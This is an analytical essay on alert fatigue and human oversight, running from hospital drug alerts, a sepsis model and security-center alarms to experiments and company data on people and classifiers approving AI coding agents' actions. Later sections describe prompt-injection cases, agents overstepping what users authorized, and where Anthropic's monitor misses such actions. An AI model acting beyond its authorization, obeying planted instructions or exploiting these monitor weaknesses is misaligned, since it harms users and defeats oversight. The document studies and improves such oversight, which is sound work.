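Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions. One sorted its warnings into tiers by severity, and the other showed them all the same way. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites the study's finding that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other. For moderately severe warnings, the rates were 29% and 10%. The mildest warnings at the tiered hospital were for information only and didn't interrupt the doctor, so there was no response to compare.

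At the tiered hospital, the most severe warnings were hard stops, so a doctor couldn't place the order without giving up one of the two drugs. This guaranteed 100% compliance, even if no doctor read the warning. The moderate warnings are a fairer test because doctors at both hospitals could override them.

Comparing the two hospitals can't isolate the effect of tiers, because the hospitals had different doctors, patients and ordering software. Any of these differences could have produced the gap of 19 percentage points in acceptance. If doctors at the tiered hospital were already more willing to follow warnings, they would have accepted more of them without any tiers. Acceptance rates from before that hospital introduced tiers would have helped, and a trial that introduced tiers on randomly chosen wards would have been better still. Tiering also both labeled the serious warnings and removed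 interruptions for the mild ones, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Severity labels alone seem to have much less effect. In one study that van der Sijs cites, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts, 96% of medium ones and 85% of low ones. In another, they overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of less serious ones, so labels may work better where the danger is obvious.

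*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorts its prescription alerts into three tiers. Its system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54% of those that set off a warning and 1% of those that set off a reminder. Only 3,427 of about 124,000 alerts, or under 3%, were mandatory. The hospital could probably have left out most of the 52,146 reminders, since so few of them led to an interception.

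A top tier can also fill up with alerts that don't belong there. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88% of them, and when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3% of cases. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused half of the alerts. Experts consulted for *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* favored sorting alerts by severity, but there was no agreement in the literature on how many levels to use or what to call them.

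### A sepsis score at one threshold

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that repeatedly calculates each patient's sepsis risk. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They used a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

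| | Score reached 6 | Score stayed below 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, giving it a recall (called sensitivity in medicine) of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%.

Many of the 843 hits would not have helped either, because doctors had already given most of those patients antibiotics in time. Only 183 had not, so a doctor would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose care the alert could have improved. An alert about an agent can likewise be correct but useless if the programmer has already noticed the mistake and stopped the agent.

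A hospital in this position needs a better model, because changing the threshold only lets it choose between missing most sepsis cases and flagging most patients. The rates in the table give a d′ of about 0.5, compared with about 2.9 for the fast first stage of Anthropic's cascade. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of sepsis cases would also flag more than 60% of the other patients.

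Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the news outlet STAT. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues tested the earlier version again, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. It did well when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but about as badly as chance when they counted only scores from before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis. The model had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. A company that tests an agent monitor on complete trajectories could overestimate its performance in the same way if the later steps include the user's complaint about what the agent did.

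### What security analysts count as false

Large organizations have a security operations center, where analysts review alerts from software that watches the network for attacks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centers and interviewed 21 from seven centers. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The paper's title comes from one analyst's estimate, and other participants gave very different figures. One said that a quarter of the alerts were legitimate.

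When the researchers asked what "false" meant, analysts distinguished between two kinds of alert. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. One company sold a fold-down "drop table", and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. In a benign trigger, the software correctly detects the condition it was set to detect, but the condition has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule might flag an outdated version of Java that the company knows about and has chosen to keep. Analysts said that most of the alerts they called false positives were benign triggers.

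They avoid calling these alerts errors because the detection was right and better detection wouldn't remove them. Removing them takes knowledge of the organization, which analysts often lack. Analysts at one center investigated a surge of unusual traffic and eventually found that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. The network team, who sat at the next desks, hadn't known about it either. Likewise, an agent monitor without access to the user's request will keep flagging deletions that the user asked for, however well it detects deletions.

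Some centers sell their services to other companies. Their analysts fear looking incompetent or incurring fines if they miss something, so they pass many doubtful alarms on to the client "to be on the safe side", which lengthens the client's queue. The people who receive an escalated alarm may also fail to act on it. When attackers broke into the retailer Target in 2013, analysts in Bangalore noticed an alarm about the malware and escalated it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detection tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say centers commonly do this because they don't trust their tools enough to let them interrupt the business.

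The interviews show how analysts think, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of alert is. The researchers recruited people through senior managers they had contact with, and most of the centers served the security industry.

### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing center

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted the kinds of alert directly. They obtained 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing center in Illinois, along with the center's reports on successful attacks. The 0.01% figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite comes from this center. The table covers the last 20 months of the data, when the center had begun to block some suspicious connections automatically.

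| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The benign triggers support what the analysts said in interviews. The 49% figure is a minimum because Yang and colleagues counted only clear cases, which took a lot of manual work with the center's staff to find. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a test that a member of the security team had set up but not documented.

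Even 0.01% overstates how often analysts met a real attack. All 1,114 true alerts came from three attacks, and one of those produced 1,101 of them. Another, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced a single alert on a day with nearly 25,000. Positive predictive value per alert can therefore mislead in either direction, since one attack may produce almost all the true alerts while detecting another depends on somebody noticing a single alert.

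Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked every day and spent one minute on each alert, each person would need more than 25 hours a day. Most of these alerts can't have received individual attention.

The center also missed attacks despite this volume. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, the network monitor revealed seven, and users or other sources reported the other four, including a small theft of data and a small batch of phishing emails. A lower threshold might not have caught these, because an attacker who logs in with a stolen password can look like a researcher working from abroad. Adding a rule did help in one case. After an intruder mined cryptocurrency unnoticed, staff wrote a rule to detect mining, and that rule produced the single alert in the later incident.

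Yang and colleagues studied one research center with an unusually open network, so the proportions at a bank could be quite different. They had no access to alerts from software on individual computers, and those alerts might have caught some of the missed attacks.

Grouping alerts shortened the queue but discarded details that investigators needed. The monitor combined an attacker's scan of 200 machines into one alert but dropped the list of machines, so investigators had to reconstruct it from connection logs, which the center deletes after two years. An agent monitor that merges 50 alerts from one trajectory would need to keep the 50 commands so that the reviewer can open them.

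### Software that sorts the queue

Ndichu and colleagues surveyed research on using AI to screen alerts that security tools have already raised. The 87 core studies in their survey cover four tasks: removing alerts that are probably harmless, ranking the rest, combining related alerts into one incident, and using language models to summarize cases or help analysts investigate. Few of the studies tested a system in a working security center. Most of the representative studies on combining alerts used public test data or simulated attacks.

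Yang and colleagues point out that public datasets usually label traffic as either benign or malicious and contain far more attacks than a real network does. They know of no dataset that tracks failed attempts and benign triggers separately, though these made up at least three-quarters of the center's alerts. A filter can therefore score very well on such data without being tested on the cases that take up most of an analyst's day. Ndichu and colleagues recommend training a filter on older alerts and testing it on newer ones, and comparing any ranking system with a simple sort by severity.

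Training a filter on analysts' past decisions raises another difficulty, because those decisions contain mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security center real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each was a true problem and why. The employees' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but hardly any of them gave a correct justification. Whether 83% is good depends on the mix of alarms. In the example of 100,000 actions, a reviewer who dismissed every alert from Anthropic's cascade would also be right 83% of the time but would stop no harm. A filter trained on that reviewer's decisions would match them perfectly by dismissing every alert.

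## Experiments on people approving the actions of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test approval prompts directly, mostly in 2026. They plant a dangerous or unwanted action among an agent's requests and record whether people approve it. Unlike the hospital trials, these experiments can measure how often people stop real problems, because the experimenters know which requests were bad.

### One dangerous command per session

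Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where they answered prompts to approve or refuse an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides in the user's place.

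The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Both blocked 137 of the same commands. The classifier also blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers blocked.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company blocked every command that either the person or the classifier rejected, it would stop 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier would stop by itself. If it let the person overrule the classifier, it would stop only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both rejected. The 13.0% is probably too low, because a person who knew that the classifier had objected would have a reason to read the command.

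A second check is most useful if it catches what the first one misses, but these testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the commands the classifier allowed also looked less alarming to people.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less at stake than a programmer at work, because the code wasn't theirs. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

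The article gives no figure for harmless commands that the testers or the classifier blocked, so readers can't use it to calculate d′ for either. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers would have had to block more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, and working on their own code seems unlikely to have made that much difference.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop of about 70% is far larger than the one-sixth drop that put the strict threshold ahead in the earlier example.

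But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized how many prompts came before the command. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts faster and is more likely to reach the fiftieth, so part of the decline could reflect which testers got that far.

The decline can't explain most of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as those who got the command early, they would have blocked about 180 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143. Even those early testers did worse than Turan's simulated reviewer at its most tired. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the misses look more like lapses of attention than reluctance to refuse doubtful cases. Many testers had probably stopped reading the prompts or never read them.

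### Standing rules that postponed the decision

If people don't read prompts because there are too many, showing them fewer should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts with 113 people who had no professional software background. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of errands, including emails and an airport trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for, such as trying to read recent bank transactions or post publicly that the user was traveling.

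One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to people for approval. Before the day began, people in the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

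| | Approve every action | Model chooses what to ask about | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but after statistical adjustment, the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points).

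People mostly used their rules to put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, only 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and people approved the other 133 themselves when prompted. If they had approved prompts about overreach at the first group's 40% rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach actions, slightly more than that group did.

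It is less clear why they approved so much. Selection may be one reason. Anyone who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, and the people who still got them may have minded less. But selection can't explain the whole difference, because people would have approved 54% of actions even if every action had led to a prompt and they had refused all those that the rules handled automatically. Writing the rules may also have made people feel that they had already protected themselves. The experiment can't test this, although people in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

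The second group offers a cleaner test of whether fewer prompts improve scrutiny, because it saw the same seven overreach actions as the first group but fewer necessary ones, so a much larger share of its prompts pointed to a real problem. People spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but didn't refuse more of the overreach. This is evidence against the claim that people judge prompts better when they get fewer of them. It doesn't show what would happen if a company cut hundreds of prompts a day to dozens, because even 18 prompts over a few minutes are too few to tire most people.

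People may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rates in the three groups were 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains.

Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more for the standing-rules group alone. In the original random sample, the standing-rules group had only 16 people and differed by 25 points from the group approving every action. The day was simulated, with no real money or data at risk, and people might have written stricter rules for their own accounts.

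Yan suggests that a system could offer to turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule, such as one that allows messages to a particular person. This could reduce prompts, but it would also make a habit of clicking "allow" permanent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that a tool shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' requests.

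### More evidence in the prompt

A permission prompt usually shows the command that an agent wants to run and leaves the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. One agent asked permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some users do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

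Even a complete description of one action can leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice data into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier copying step and the user's original instruction.

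Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect (for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows), though not whether this broke the user's instructions. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

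| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.4 |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.6 |
| Same facts, organized around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.8 |

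The d′ values in the last column are approximate because they were calculated from pooled decisions, with each refusal counted as an alarm. They suggest people became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. People also became more willing to refuse requests in general. With the fourth prompt, they refused 14% of harmless requests and 76% of unsafe ones. If they had only become more willing to refuse, they would have refused about 57% of unsafe requests at the same 14% rate for harmless ones.

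Being more willing to refuse can protect people by itself. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied *dark patterns*, which are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a preselected paid extra. In 14 of 16 tasks, people who supervised an agent that operated a screen were less likely to fall for these designs. The researchers attributed this to caution, because participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. They also found that supervisors had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

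Most of the improvement in Hossain and colleagues' experiment came from adding evidence, and the gain from organizing it is uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the chronological log and 29 of 120 with the organized version. After adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organized version, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

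The statements about combined effects were also correct throughout the experiment. In practice a monitor would have to produce them, and Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. They didn't test how people react to a wrong or incomplete statement, and they warn that a mistake stated confidently could mislead the reviewer.

The organized prompt took about twice as long to judge as the short one, so using it can mean stopping fewer unsafe requests when reviewers' time is limited. At the median times, a reviewer can judge about 220 short prompts or 108 organized ones in an hour. Suppose 220 requests arrive in an hour and any that the reviewer doesn't reach run anyway. With short prompts, the reviewer would stop 45% of the unsafe requests. With organized ones, the reviewer would see only about half the requests and stop 76% of the unsafe ones among them,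 or about 37% of all the unsafe requests.

The better prompt therefore does worse if the company picks requests for review at random. It does better if a monitor picks them and the half it sends to the reviewer contains more than about 60% of the unsafe requests. Even a weak monitor should exceed that share, so a company that adds evidence to its prompts should raise the alert threshold at the same time.

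### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

Making an agent's work easier to review doesn't always help people find mistakes in it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. The standard display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. A new display added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions and links from each item to the evidence.

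When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

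People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with average confidence rising from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed because it followed the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the display put a green check mark next to the requirement. In an earlier test of three designs, several people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. People in that test made the fewest correct judgments of wrong answers when they used the flowchart, the design that emphasized the process most.

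Twelve people are too few to measure these effects precisely, but programmers were also overconfident in a larger experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. The programmers had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

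People were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a company can't rely on their confidence to decide which approvals to check again. The time they spend may be a better guide, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. However, some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code.

### Prompt volume over months

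Hour-long experiments can't show how people change over months of reviewing agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI agents on public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

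Approval rates for changes written by people did not rise over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern best, partly because the reviewers who began to approve more also commented less. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they found fewer faults. The agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved, which would justify more approvals. The researchers had no direct measure of whether it did.

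Prompt volume is therefore the least settled of the three influences on reviewers. Yan's first two groups saw the same overreach in queues of different lengths, but both queues were short. Yu and colleagues followed people for long enough, but they couldn't separate the effect of doing many reviews from the effect of changes in the code. An experiment could test the effect of volume directly by randomly giving some reviewers 20 prompts a day and others 200, with the same dangerous actions in both queues.

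### Session length and reminders of failure

The evidence on session length is mixed, though stronger in one direction. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is large, but the number of earlier prompts may not have caused all of it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers improved during the session, fixing 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They saw how their first three solutions performed before starting the last three, so feedback may have helped, as it did in the vigilance experiments. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every programmer received feedback and there was no group to compare them with.

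Seeing the agent's code fail the automatic checks seemed to make the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when they completed one task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between hidden defects that came before such a failure and those that came after it. If the effect is real, an occasional planted failure would keep reviewers alert only for the next decision or so.

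### Warnings at the risky moment

The case for changing what people see is stronger, because several experiments varied it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a résumé led a hiring assistant to favor that candidate. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of warning and asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual.

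Only 8.6% of participants who saw a general notice at the start noticed a problem, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a small reminder with every response and 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert at the suspicious output. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. If the smaller numbers are right, the difference between the reminder and the interruption is three people. Three-quarters of those interrupted by the alert still reported nothing unusual, so a well-timed warning alone doesn't get most people to notice what is wrong.

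Technical expertise didn't help in that experiment. With the general notice, 6.8% of technical professionals and 9.6% of other users noticed a problem, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, however, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. Finding a fault in code takes programming skill, but noticing that a trusted assistant is working for someone else may depend more on suspicion.

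Another approach is to prevent more bad actions before a person has to judge them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for people to supervise agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the strategy centered on a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred.

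It is unclear how much a better prompt would help in ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were malicious, and people refused 45% of those even with the shortest prompt. In Yan's first group, 39% of the requests were overreach, and people refused 60% of them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and refused 13.6% of these commands. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rarity, but Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. They recommend that future experiments vary how often violations occur.

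## What companies report from deployed agent monitors

In the experiments on approval prompts, researchers decided which actions were dangerous and when people would see them. Companies that run agent monitors have records of ordinary work, in which nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from such records, but both companies sell the agents and choose what to publish, so the figures they leave out matter too.

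### Auto mode, step by step

Before auto mode, programmers who were tired of approving Claude Code's actions had two alternatives. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach but needs new settings for each new capability, or they could turn off every check. Anthropic built auto mode as a middle course, in which an action goes through up to three steps:

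1. A fixed list allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text. Users can add rules that allow more.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder run without a check, because the user can review them with version control, software that records each change to the code.
3. Every other action, such as a shell command or a request to a website, goes to the two-stage cascade described earlier, a fast filter followed by a reasoning check.

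The same model runs both stages of the cascade and applies more than twenty default rules about what to block. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services that the user never mentioned, and bypassing review or disrupting colleagues' work. The model then checks for exceptions and for signs that the user authorized the action. By default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so a company has to list any other servers it wants the model to trust.

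The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it into a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and contents made the model worse at catching agents that overstepped. The model had the fewest misses when it received only the actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

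After a block, the agent either finds a safer approach on its own or asks the user for permission. The limits of three blocks in a row and twenty in a session are meant for an agent that can't make progress. If the agent reaches either limit when no user is available, the program stops. A false alarm therefore often leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt the user. In the earlier example, the cascade flagged 483 of 100,000 actions, but under this arrangement many of those would never reach a person. Anthropic can therefore set a lower alert threshold than a company that sends every flagged action to a reviewer.

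### Fewer false alarms and more misses

Anthropic measured the system with and without the reasoning check. An action is overeager if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user authorized.

| | Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
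| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, but it also wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager ones. That tradeoff is good if a person has to review every remaining flag, but less so if a blocked agent only has to retry. Even automatic retries take time, though, and an agent that is wrongly blocked on one action in twelve would make slow progress.

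With nine misses among the 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher in ordinary use. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the test contains no overreach that went unnoticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these same actions, and systems usually do better on the cases used to tune them than on new ones. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the roughly 40 actions behind the 0.4% figure were all harmless.

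In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the model might take this as permission to overwrite the code's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions and found no version that gained more than it lost. A reviewer from another team would struggle with the same cases because only the user knows what the request meant, but the user could settle most of them by answering one question.

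Giving the model more context has helped with other cases. By August 2026 it could check whether code was about to go to a public or a private repository, and whether a command would discard work not saved to version control. These additions improve the monitor's sensitivity without moving its threshold. Anthropic has also put some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, in a category that the model should never approve. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

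### What users did with their prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

The approval rate alone can't show that users are inattentive, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of inattention, because they approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who refused most often may have switched to auto mode and stopped getting prompts.

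The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, so they clearly read some requests. But plans are written in ordinary language, come up less often than commands and determine whether users get the result they want. Users might also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they see any danger in it. The 39% therefore doesn't show that they would notice one harmful step in a plan they otherwise liked.

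Many users had also arranged to get fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere the user can. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, and in the second, about half did.

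Anthropic's figure of 62% covers everyone who had ever turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, though the second choice may exempt only one harmless command. More worryingly, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, users who judged every action perfectly in the other sessions would still stop only 75% of the harmful actions. By comparison, auto mode caught 83% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test.

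OpenAI noticed similar rules among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of people who used Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command that began with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another Codex session without restrictions.

Like hospital staff who silence a monitor, these users lost the useful warnings along with the useless ones. A narrow rule avoids this problem. For example, allowing only the command that runs a project's tests removes a prompt that would rarely have been useful. Auto mode keeps narrow rules but suspends broad ones until the user switches to another mode.

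### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 to find out whether auto mode prevents harm. Its safety software had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, where 0 was a change the user could fully reverse, 7 was deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

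Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic recommends manually reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three Anthropic customers use the system. An engineer at one of them, the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode and verifies each action when working on live infrastructure. Such sessions offer more chances to damage a live database, so serious harm would be more common in them even if both kinds of check worked equally well. But Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, and riskier work should mainly affect the higher levels.

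Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode were seriously harmful, and the safety software flagged all 10, plus 149 harmless sessions with manual approval and 407 in auto mode. Seriously harmful sessions would then make up 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, even though auto mode was no safer. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions the software flagged in each mode, or how many sessions the model graded.

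Session length may bias the comparison in the other direction, against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, they also contain more opportunities for harm, and a comparison per action would favor auto mode more than these figures do. Anthropic could have resolved much of this uncertainty when it made auto mode the default in August by delaying the change for a random group of users and comparing harm in the two groups.

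The number of blocks doesn't show whether a monitor is catching harmful actions. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts in a Gusto team's analysis contained at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the system is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the system wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about one in ten sessions of 26 actions will contain a block even when the agent does nothing wrong.

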